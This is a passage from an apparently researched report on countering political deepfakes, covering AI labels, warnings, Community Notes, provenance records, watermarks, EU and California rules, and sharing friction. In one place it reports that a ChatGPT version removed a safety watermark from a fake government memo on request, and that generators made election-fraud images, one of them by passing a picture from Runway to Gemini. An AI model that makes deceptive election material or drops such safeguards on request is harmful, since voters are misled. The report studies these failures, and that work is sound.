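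All the images in these experiments were misleading, so the results don't show how AI labels affect true posts. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, 11,044 people judged political news posts, some true and some misleading. Labels on AI images made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true. By contrast, in two experiments on political images, *It Works When It Works* found that labels changed people's views of who or what had made an image, but not whether they thought it was true or would engage with it. It is therefore unclear how much an AI label affects belief in the claim itself.

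AI labels can also make people too trusting of unlabeled content. In a survey of 1,354 people reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels made participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Most misleading images on X are real pictures with false captions, so this effect could cancel much of the labels' benefit.

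AI labels seem to do almost nothing to make written arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although almost 95% of the people who saw the label believed it. Even at the edge of that interval, the label cancelled only about a sixth of the persuasion. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label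 on a news article about a policy made the article seem less accurate but did not significantly change support for the policy.

This result probably doesn't apply to deepfakes. The strength of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a video of a confession is evidence only if the confession happened. People who know that a confession is fake ought to ignore it.

### Warnings that a video is fake

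Warnings have worked fairly well on ordinary false news. Wittenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which labeling claims rejected by fact-checkers generally reduced belief and sharing, even among people inclined to see the labels as biased. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) found that warnings reduced trust in false posts more than they reduced willingness to share them. Warnings from fact-checkers or an AI tool reduced sharing the most, while warnings from other users had no significant effect on sharing.

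Deepfakes seem harder to counter. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, people watched a deepfake in which a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a video in which background noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The table shows the averages from the second experiment.

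| What people watched | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, warning that this video is one | 0.62 |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 |
| Real video, wrongly described as a deepfake | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points compared with the control group. With a specific warning, the increase was 0.91 points, so the warning removed about 63% of the video's influence. These figures are rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. Of the 47 people who read either warning and then said the video was a deepfake, 21 still relied on what it showed to conclude that the official was guilty. The last row also shows how a mistaken label can help a politician caught on a real recording.

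The third experiment used a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. Half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still thought she was guilty because of the video.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some of this may come from the fictional setting. People judging an invented man from one invented video may treat the video as part of the story. Voters know more about a real candidate. But fact-checks did not repair politicians' reputations in the study PsyPost described, which used deepfakes of two real politicians, Nancy Pelosi in the United States and Sybrand Buma in the Netherlands.

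The experiments closest to the Talarico case are in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026). In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in the UK read about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake of a supposed witness accusing a local politician of being the driver. A warning that the video was probably a deepfake lowered people's belief in his guilt, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had not seen the video did. In the second experiment, some people also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. The warning and the convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect.

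Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept relying on the accusation because they had no other explanation for the crash. If that is right, warnings may work better on a video like the Talarico one, which invented the crime as well as the culprit, because viewers who reject it have nothing left to explain. But people in these experiments saw the warning on its own for at least five seconds before the video, and a small label under a post on a phone is much easier to miss.

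### Fakes that nobody labels

If a platform labels only some fakes, people may take the lack of a label as a sign that a post is real. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020. In their first experiment, warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised belief in the other headlines by 0.011.

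Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether the same happens with images. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, mostly on political subjects. Six had AI-made or AI-altered images and six had real news photographs. For two-thirds of participants, three of the six AI images were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". With either label, people's belief that the event in the image had happened fell by about 0.09 on the same scale. Belief in images without a label rose by 0.019.

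Most of that rise may be harmless, because belief in the real photographs rose by 0.024, while belief in the unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that people thought unlabelled content was more authentic after seeing labels on other posts.

Whether partial labelling does more good than harm depends on how many fakes get a label. If a platform labels a share q of them, then on the German figures:

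- Average change in belief in fakes = −0.09 × q + 0.019 × (1 − q)

The two terms cancel out when q is about 17%. Labeling therefore lowers average belief in fakes if a platform labels more than about one fake in six, and raises it otherwise. With the smaller figure for AI images, the break-even point is about one in nine. But participants in the experiment saw labels on half of the fakes. People who rarely see labels have less reason to draw conclusions from a missing one, so the break-even point in a real feed is probably lower.

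Platforms may not always be far above that point. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label synthetic content, but they did so inconsistently. These files should have been easy to label because they came from companies that had promised to mark their output, whereas someone who wants to deceive voters can choose a tool that adds no mark.

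### Community Notes after they appear

Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys. Warnings are hard to study on a real platform because companies choose which posts to label. Trump's labelled tweets spread further than his unlabelled ones in 2020, for example, probably because Twitter labelled the more explosive ones. Community Notes are easier to study because X publishes the notes and their ratings.

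Volunteers propose notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate them. A note stays hidden until enough people who have usually disagreed in the past rate it helpful. This rule is meant to stop one political side from using notes against the other. As a result, a note correcting a fake about a candidate generally needs support from people who would normally side with the candidate's opponents.

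Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in the corrected version of *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated that after a note appeared, posts got 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes and 13.5% fewer views than they would have without it. Over a post's whole life, the note reduced views by only 5.5%, because many people had seen the post before the note appeared.

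Reposts fell much more than the surveys of AI labels would lead us to expect. A note explains why the post is misleading, so it is closer to a fact-check than an AI label, and people may also be embarrassed to repost something with a visible correction. Views fell much less than reposts, probably because X kept recommending the post whether or not anyone reposted it.

An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts after Twitter introduced the system. Both findings can be true. A note can sharply reduce the spread of a post that gets one early, but most posts get a note late or never, so the system as a whole has little effect.

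The University of Rochester reports that authors were 32% more likely to delete their own posts when the attached note was public than when it was not. A public note may persuade a politician or an influencer with a reputation to protect, but a Russian operator with a throwaway account has no such reason to delete a post.

### Slow notes and notes that never appear

ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. If the rate of new views halves every six hours, a post has had 82% of its views by then. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research with a similar finding, that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. Slaughter and colleagues' figures suggest that notes appear earlier in a post's spread. If a 13.5% fall in later views amounts to 5.5% of all views, roughly 41% of the views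 were still to come when the note appeared. The studies cover different posts and periods, and views may also continue after likes and reposts have slowed.

Most proposed Community Notes never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, or 10%, and 30% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, so about 7% of the proposed notes appeared and stayed up. *Needs More Ratings* reports that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any.

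The system does worse in emergencies, when false claims spread fastest. In ISD's sample of popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, 10% got a visible note, which took an average of 46 hours to appear. At that average, any note on an election fake posted two days before the vote would appear at about the time the polls opened.

Coverage also varies by language. According to the cross-language comparison *Community Notes* (2025), raters found an average of 10.9% of notes helpful in languages with more than 1,000 notes, but 6.9% in Dutch and 5.8% in Polish. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no helpful notes. Notes are therefore a weaker check on an operation aimed at voters in a small country than on one aimed at Americans.

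Writing more notes won't solve this without more raters. X has let outside developers run AI note writers since July 2025. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that proposed notes grew 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Multiplying the two shows that the total number of ratings barely changed.

### Notes on AI-made video

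Chrysidis and colleagues' collection covers notes from January 2021 to January 2026, so it can show how well the system handles AI-made media. The median time until somebody proposed a note was 11.3 hours for AI-made videos and 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones. But raters agreed more easily on notes for AI-made videos. They reached a verdict on at least one note for 36% of AI-made videos and 30% of miscaptioned ones, and they rated 81% and 71% of the notes helpful, respectively.

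The helpful share presumably counts only notes that reached a verdict. If so, about 29% of the AI-made videos with a proposed note ended up with a visible one (0.362 × 0.814), compared with about 21% of the miscaptioned videos. The true figures could differ because the collection leaves out posts that their authors or X had deleted before the researchers looked. It also can't include fakes on which nobody proposed a note.

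AI-made posts also spread further than other posts. Among videos, they were 1.25 times as common in the most viral 1% as in the whole collection, and among images, 1.56 times. People tended to like them without replying or reposting, so viewers may find fewer objections in the replies.

Raters may agree more easily because checking whether AI made a video is simpler than judging whether a caption is unfair. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws help, but that advantage will shrink as video models improve. Some contributors already support their notes with a chatbot's verdict. When the researchers tested three such models on images from the collection, the best was right about 70% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a note that relies on a wrong verdict could discredit a real image.

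### The same clip labelled or deleted

In the running example, the platform deletes a clip at 400,000 of an expected 1,000,000 views, and 100,000 of the 150,000 displaced views come with a correction. If the platform instead attached a note at the same moment, and the note cut later views by the 13.5% that Slaughter and colleagues found, it would prevent 81,000 of the remaining 600,000 views.

| Platform's choice | Views before it acts | Later views without a correction | Later views with a correction | Total |
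|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the clip alone | 400,000 | 600,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Attach a note | 400,000 | 0 | 519,000 | 919,000 |
| Delete the clip | 400,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 550,000 |

Deletion leads to far fewer total views. For the totals to be equal, displacement would have to replace 519,000 of the 600,000 prevented views, a D of about 0.87. But the note leaves fewer uncorrected views, 400,000 compared with 450,000, because everyone who watches later can see the correction.

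Which choice is better therefore depends on how much a correction helps. Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment suggests that about 37% of a deepfake's influence remains after a warning, and Spearing and colleagues' results suggest that half or more does. If a corrected view does half as much harm as an uncorrected one, the clip with a note does as much harm as 659,500 uncorrected views, and the deleted clip as much as 500,000. Deletion still does less harm, but by a smaller margin than the totals suggest. It would lose its advantage if D rose above about 0.43 and none of the people who found the clip elsewhere saw a correction. Takedowns of anonymous posts probably rarely displace that many views. The calculation also assumes that everyone notices the note, which favours labelling.

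A warning shown from the start can do better than a late one, because it also covers the first 400,000 views. If all million viewers saw it, the harm would equal that of 500,000 uncorrected views, the same as for the deletion. But a platform that knows at upload that a clip is a harmful fake could block it instead. Early labels are more useful when the platform knows only that AI made the file, although an AI label probably removes much less than half of the harm.

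A label also does less than a deletion for someone like Haya Akbik, whose name and picture would have stayed on the fake newscast.

Labelling gives people less reason to move a clip elsewhere than removal does, since they can still watch it where they found it and the poster keeps the account. However, a screen recording of a labelled video posted on another service normally lacks the label. X can show a note about an image or video on other X posts that contain the same media, but not on TikTok or in a WhatsApp group. *Community Notes Across Platforms* examined whether other services could reuse X's notes by looking for the same claims on Bluesky during two weeks in May and June. Some of the matching posts appeared after the note was visible on X, so Bluesky could in principle have shown it from the first view. Others appeared earlier, so Bluesky could only have added the note later.

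## Provenance records and watermarks

A platform can label or delete an AI-made file only if it recognises the file as AI-made, and software that judges by appearance makes many mistakes. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, found that five leading detection tools collectively misclassified 13.33% of authentic images as AI-generated, and one of them misclassified 40%. The program that makes a file can instead mark it, either by attaching a record or by hiding a watermark in the picture or sound.

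### Signed records

The main standard for attached records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Users see the records under the name Content Credentials. They work like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes down what it did to the file, for example that it made the picture with generative AI.
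2. It calculates an exact hash of the file and puts the hash in the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner.
4. If somebody edits the file in another program that supports the standard, that program adds its own signed record and keeps the old one.
5. A platform that receives the file recalculates the hash, checks the signature and certificate, and can then show the record to users.

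If a file matches its signed provenance record, the platform knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but not whether the picture shows something real. For example, a camera that signs its photos will create a valid record for a photo of a deepfake on a good screen.

Keeping the older records matters because people combine tools. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Testers asked Runway, an image and video generator, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, and it drew ordinary mail instead. They then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which added the ballots. A complete record of the final picture would list both programs.

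### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it doesn't disappear when software discards the attached data. Google's SynthID marks the output of the company's generators with small changes that people can't notice but a matching detector can find.

An older and simpler method shows why this is possible. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, with brightness levels from 0 to 255. The generator follows a secret random pattern, adding 1 to the brightness of about half the pixels and subtracting 1 from the rest. To check a picture, the detector multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by the pattern's +1 or −1 and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture the results mostly cancel out. If pixels typically differ from the average by 30 levels, the total is usually within about 30,000 of zero (30 × √1,000,000). In a marked picture every pixel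 contributes an extra 1, so the total is about a million, or 33 times the usual variation.

The watermark can therefore still be detected after a lot of damage. A detector that requires a total of five times the usual variation would wrongly flag only about one in 3.5 million unmarked pictures. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its size still leaves a total of about 17 times the usual variation, provided the detector can identify which part of the pattern remains. If compression destroys 80% of the signal in the full picture, the total is still nearly seven times the usual variation.

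SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, and real files are messier than this example. Having another AI model redraw a picture can sometimes remove its watermark. Public evidence on how well SynthID survives is limited but encouraging. NewsGuard, the company that employs Blachez and colleagues, removed the visible watermarks from pictures made by Google's image generator, and Gemini still recognised them in all five tests.

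### One clip from generator to repost

Sora, OpenAI's video generator, attached provenance records called Content Credentials to its videos. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a video kept its record if the user clicked the download button but lost it if the user right-clicked and chose "Save as". The table tracks a clip that starts with both a record and a watermark.

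| Step | Signed record | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The generator makes the clip | Present | Present |
| A user downloads it | Depends on how they save it | Present |
| A platform compresses it after upload | Lost or no longer valid, unless the platform writes a new one | Probably survives |
| Another user records the screen | Lost | May survive, but weaker |
| That user posts the recording elsewhere | Nothing left to read | Useful only if the new platform has the right detector |

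Uploading a file to a platform can invalidate its provenance record, because compression changes the file and the hash in the record no longer matches. To preserve the provenance information, the platform has to read the record when the file arrives, then either save what it found or sign a new record.

In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video to eight platforms, in a test that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Only YouTube added a warning, and it put the warning in the video's description, where few people would look. *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025), a summary of the test, reports that most of the platforms stripped or ignored the metadata.

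### What a missing mark shows

A valid provenance record is good evidence of where a file came from, but a missing one is very weak evidence of anything. Most genuine footage has no record, and people can remove the record from a fake or use a generator that never adds one. Anyone who runs an open-source generator on their own computer can also switch off its marking.

In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 reported videos are deepfakes. If half of the deepfakes have a readable mark, the platform finds 150 immediately. Deepfakes then make up 150 of the 850 unmarked videos, or 18%, so the lack of a mark is weak evidence that a video is not a deepfake. But people who want to deceive voters have a reason to avoid marks. If only 15 of the deepfakes have one, deepfakes make up 285 of the 985 unmarked videos, or 29%, which is almost the same as the 30% before anyone checked.

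A missing signature is a good reason to doubt a recording if its supposed publisher signs everything. If RTÉ had signed all its bulletins and platforms had preserved the signatures, the lack of one would have been a good reason to doubt the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a leaked recording of a politician, because the leaker may have deliberately removed anything that could identify them.

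Marks can also make real media look fake. In 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" labels on photographs that people had only retouched, and after complaints it changed the wording to "AI info". A politician's supporters could similarly discredit a real, damaging recording by running it through an AI editor and pointing to the watermark. A signed record can show whether a picture was slightly edited or fully generated, but a label that says only "AI" leaves that out.

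### How many marked files platforms label

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, has twice tested whether platforms label AI-made files. In autumn 2025 it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

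When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. That is close to the rate estimated earlier from a German experiment, at which labelling some fakes makes the unlabelled ones believable enough to cancel the benefit.

Some of the failures began with the tools that generated the files. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, so the files they missed must have come from Google's or Meta's tools. Meta didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

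If 40% of political deepfakes came from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, a platform that labelled 67% of those would label only 27% of all political deepfakes. Neither audit included X or Facebook, where the Talarico and Connolly videos spread.

The audits may understate what platforms know. Andy Parsons, who works on the standard at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform could use a mark to choose which posts to review without showing users the mark.

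### Asking a chatbot

Many people now check suspicious pictures by asking a chatbot. In November 2025 Google's AI mode wrongly identified a picture of Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, as authentic. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found the picture's creator and established that Google's AI had generated it, as RNZ (2025) reported. In January 2026 NewsGuard tested chatbots on Sora videos without visible watermarks. Grok failed to identify 95% of them as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%.

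The Brennan Center ran similar tests on election material between February and August 2026. Its staff used AI tools to make fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. The staff then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves.

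After California's marking law took effect on 2 August, the centre tested the chatbots again. Its vice president, Lawrence Norden, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that only Gemini looked at the metadata and improved as a result. Gemini also became more careful, telling users what the metadata showed and that they would need other sources too, which is the right way to treat a missing mark. In October, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots still weren't looking for the labels.

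A chatbot that doesn't check for these marks has to guess from the picture whether it is AI-generated, which gets harder as image generators improve. Companies could fix much of this problem by connecting their chatbots to the detectors they already have. But those detectors wouldn't cover other companies' output, and Norden pointed out that the California law doesn't require marks that competitors' tools can read.

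Visible watermarks have also been unreliable. In the centre's first round of tests, one version of ChatGPT offered to make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark, but a faster version removed the watermark on request. By October, OpenAI had fixed this, and ChatGPT was answering election-fraud prompts with cartoons. But Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) concluded from the October tests of six image generators that only one company had made real safety improvements.

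### Legal duties

The European Union and California both began requiring marks on 2 August 2026.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Companies that provide generative AI systems | Mark output in a machine-readable format | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | People and organisations that use AI professionally to make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
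| California AI Transparency Act | Generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users | Embed hidden marks, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detector | 2 August 2026 |
| California's 2025 amendment | Large online platforms | Show users the provenance data in a file and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the later date for older AI systems comes from a package of amendments. The package gave generators already on the market four more months to comply, until after the US midterms. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

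A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. It asks AI providers to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of the metadata, although the code doesn't name it (IPTC, 2026). The code requires several layers because no single technique is currently enough, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. Signatories also agree to provide a detector whose results ordinary people can understand (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). For satire, the code asks for a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

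Early compliance was poor. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes how Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked 13 companies after the August deadline. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image made by the company's own tool.

The EU rules also leave a gap, because Article 50 applies to the companies that make AI systems and to those who use them, but not to the platforms that host the results. The Digital Services Act mentions marking deepfakes as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks, but doesn't make it a general duty. The California amendment addresses this gap more directly.

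### Marks as a help to takedowns

Most of the delay before a takedown seems to come before anyone notices a post, but a platform can check for a watermark during upload. In the earlier example, a classifier searching a million political videos flagged about ten real ones for every deepfake it found. If 300 of the 1,000 deepfakes had a watermark, a detector could find those 300 and would rarely flag footage made and edited without AI. It would also flag every watermarked AI-made cartoon and backdrop, so the platform would still need reviewers.

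A mark speeds up the decision more under some rules than others. Under South Korea's pre-election ban, the hardest part is determining whether AI made the video, and a mark shows that. A mark would also have helped with the Talarico video, because a man's testimony is worthless as evidence if no camera filmed him. It helps much less under rules that forbid only deceptive posts.

Watermarks could also help with regenerated clips, which hash matching can't recognise. In the earlier example, half of the new posts were regenerated clips, and 60% of all new posts got through. If regenerated clips are a share r of new posts, and the platform can read a watermark in a share w of those clips, the unrecognised share of new posts falls by w × r. With a w of 40%, it falls from 60% to 40%. The platform can't delete the extra 20% on that basis alone, because a watermark doesn't show that a clip breaks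 a rule. It could send a reviewer the watermarked clips that repeat a claim it has already rejected.

The same approach would make YouTube's likeness detection more useful. If eight of the 20 deepfakes in the earlier example had a watermark, the candidate's staff could start with those instead of watching all 2,000 videos.

Some watermarks can hold a short code that leads to a stored copy of the signed record. Two platforms that read the same code would know they had versions of the same file, even if a screen recording had changed its hash. Researchers could then follow a deleted clip from one platform to another and compare the timing of its views, giving them evidence they now lack on whether takedowns move views elsewhere. This would require platforms to share detectors and data. It could also expose satirists and dissidents if the code led back to the account that made the file.

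If platforms remove or limit marked files more often, more people will strip the marks. A screen recording already removes the signed record and takes no technical skill. Platforms therefore have a reason to review marked posts without penalizing them for the mark itself, so that people with nothing to hide leave it in place.

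## Friction and reduced distribution

A platform can also leave a political fake up and slow its spread. Friction is an added step or limit that makes sharing slower or harder, such as a prompt before a repost. Downranking lowers a post's place in feeds and recommendations, so fewer people see it. Either can greatly reduce a clip's audience without stopping its spread completely.

### The reproduction number

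Suppose 200 people see each share of a clip, and 0.6% of them share it. Each sharer brings in 1.2 new sharers on average, a figure called the reproduction number, R. After 20 rounds, one poster has led to about 225 sharers, and the total is still growing.

Now suppose a prompt cuts the share of viewers who pass the clip on from 0.6% to 0.45%, or downranking cuts the viewers of each share from 200 to 150. Either change lowers R to 0.9. Each round is then smaller than the last, and growth ends although nobody has deleted anything. When R is below 1, the branching formula from the discussion of 24-hour takedowns gives the average final total, counting the original poster:

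- Total sharers per original poster = 1 / (1 − R)

Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total from 10 to 5, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 only reduces the total from 2 to 1.7. Friction therefore matters most for clips that are close to going viral.

Lowering R earlier also limits the clip's spread more. If the platform lowers R from 1.2 to 0.9 after the tenth round, the clip ends with about 88 sharers, compared with about 570 if it waits until the twentieth, when many more people are already passing it on.

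The formula gives the total number of sharers for each original poster, so keeping R below 1 offers less protection against an operator with many accounts. If 1,000 accounts post the same fake and R is 0.9, about 10,000 accounts will share it. R is also an average, and one share by a very large account can bring in thousands of new sharers.

### Prompts before sharing

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button. Anyone who pressed it got a box inviting them to add a comment, though they could leave it empty. Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell 23% and quote tweets, which include a comment, rose 26%, for a combined drop of 20%. A cut of that size would lower a reproduction number of 1.2 to 0.96, just enough to end growth.

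The prompt did not make people more selective. In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) examined more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets and found that retweets fell by over 15% on average. Outlets with poor accuracy records lost no more than the others, and possibly less. Retweets fell about 20% for left-wing outlets but only 5% for right-wing ones, apparently because conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. A 5% cut would lower an R of 1.2 only to 1.14, so the clip would keep spreading.

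Twitter's prompt slowed true news at least as much as false news, and one political side's news more than the other's. Visits from Twitter to the outlets' own websites also fell. Twitter dropped the prompt on 16 December 2020, saying that it hadn't produced the thoughtful comments the company wanted. Single-word comments made up 45% of the extra quote tweets.

The wording of a prompt can make it more selective. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, ran an experiment with 3,501 American Twitter users during the 2022 midterm campaign. Each person saw four political tweets, two true and two false, and could share one of them on their own account. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four extra steps or to none.

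| Step before sharing | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 30% |
| One extra click to confirm | 24% | No effect |
| Warning that false news is common | 17% | 38% |
| Offer of a fact-check of the false tweets | 14% | 22% |
| Request to rate each tweet's accuracy and political slant | 14% | No effect |

The general warning did best overall, because it cut false sharing by about two-fifths and raised true sharing. But people could share only one tweet, so some who decided against a false one may have picked a true one instead, whereas in a real feed they might have shared nothing. Sharing rates in the study were also far higher than on a real platform, where fewer than one in a hundred viewers shared the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly.

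Guriev and colleagues estimated that changes in what people believed about the tweets explained almost none of the steps' effect, even when the step was a fact-check. The prompts mostly made people think about their reputation, and the extra steps made sharing more of a nuisance. An operator with throwaway accounts has no reputation to protect, so prompts can work only on the real users who might share a fake.

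*Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment* (Calianos, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found that reminding people to think about accuracy modestly improved their discernment, the gap between their willingness to share true news and false news. Such a reminder probably helps less with a realistic deepfake than with a dubious headline. People can often spot an implausible headline once they stop to think, but thinking harder about a convincing video of a confession won't help them recognize that AI made it.

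Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, used a simulation to compare slowing people down with teaching them to choose better posts. In their model, users normally reshare the most engaging posts they see. Friction stops a fixed proportion of reshares, and users who encounter it may learn to choose posts by quality instead of engagement.

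Friction alone reduced the number of posts but did not raise their average quality, because it blocked good and bad posts alike. Average quality rose by more than a third when friction stopped one reshare in ten and every user who was stopped learned from it. Stopping more reshares brought no further gain, because users had fewer chances to apply what they had learned. Jahn and colleagues suggest teaching users through short quizzes on a platform's rules, and propose a field experiment to test the quizzes.

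However, average quality is the wrong measure for a single harmful fake. Friction that blocks a tenth of all resharing also blocks about a tenth of the fake's reshares, which may be enough to push its R below 1.

### Limits on forwarding and resharing

Forwarding limits are one of the few measures that work in encrypted chats, because a messaging app can count forwards without reading the message. WhatsApp once let users forward a message to 256 chats at a time, but later cut the limit to 20 and then to five. Melo, Vieira and colleagues tested these limits in a simulation in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). To build it, they joined thousands of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and tracked 784,000 different images around each country's election.

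The limit of five slowed a message's spread by up to about a hundredfold compared with the limit of 256, but highly viral messages still reached nearly everyone in the network. In one version of the simulation for India, 60% of users had seen the message within 200 minutes, even with the limit of five. In Indonesia's much slower network, a message took more than two weeks to reach 80% of users.

The limit failed to stop these messages because each chat could be a group. WhatsApp groups could have up to 256 members at the time, so five forwards could reach 1,280 people. For the message to die out (R below 1), fewer than one of those people, on average, would have to forward it again, which seems unlikely for a shocking video in a political group.

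The results describe public groups under WhatsApp's 2019 rules, but most WhatsApp conversations are private. WhatsApp has since tightened its rules for frequently forwarded messages. It also labels a message "Forwarded many times" once it has passed through a chain of five or more chats, which Meta says helps slow rumours.

A platform can also stop resharing altogether. When Twitter blocked retweets of 16 of Trump's tweets in 2020, they almost stopped spreading there, though the same messages did well on Facebook. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) tested a broader version on Facebook during the 2020 election. For three months, a random group of consenting American users had feeds without any reshared posts. They saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news, but the study found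 no detectable change in their beliefs or opinions.

Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, that there was "limited evidence" of effects on attitudes or on behaviour off the platform. A false accusation about a candidate could still do harm. The experiment removed reshares of every kind, and a single vivid fake circulating for two weeks may affect opinion of one candidate in a way a survey of general attitudes would miss.

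The experiment also removed reshares from only some people's feeds, while everyone else went on resharing. It therefore measured what a person misses without reshares, not how far a viral post spreads when nobody can reshare it. Because a post's spread depends on everyone's behaviour, removing the share button for all users would probably cut a fake's reach much more than removing reshares from some feeds.

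### Downranking

From 2016, Facebook worked with fact-checkers and reduced the reach of posts they rated false. It also downranked everything from pages, websites and groups that repeatedly shared such posts. In *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*, Facebook (2021) extended the penalties to individual accounts.

*Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* measured engagement rather than views to test the policy. An account could be downranked after two false posts in 90 days, so the researchers compared engagement when an account met that threshold with engagement when it did not.

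| Whom Facebook downranked | How the researchers found them | Median change in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Administrators posted Facebook's notice of reduced distribution | −16% per post |
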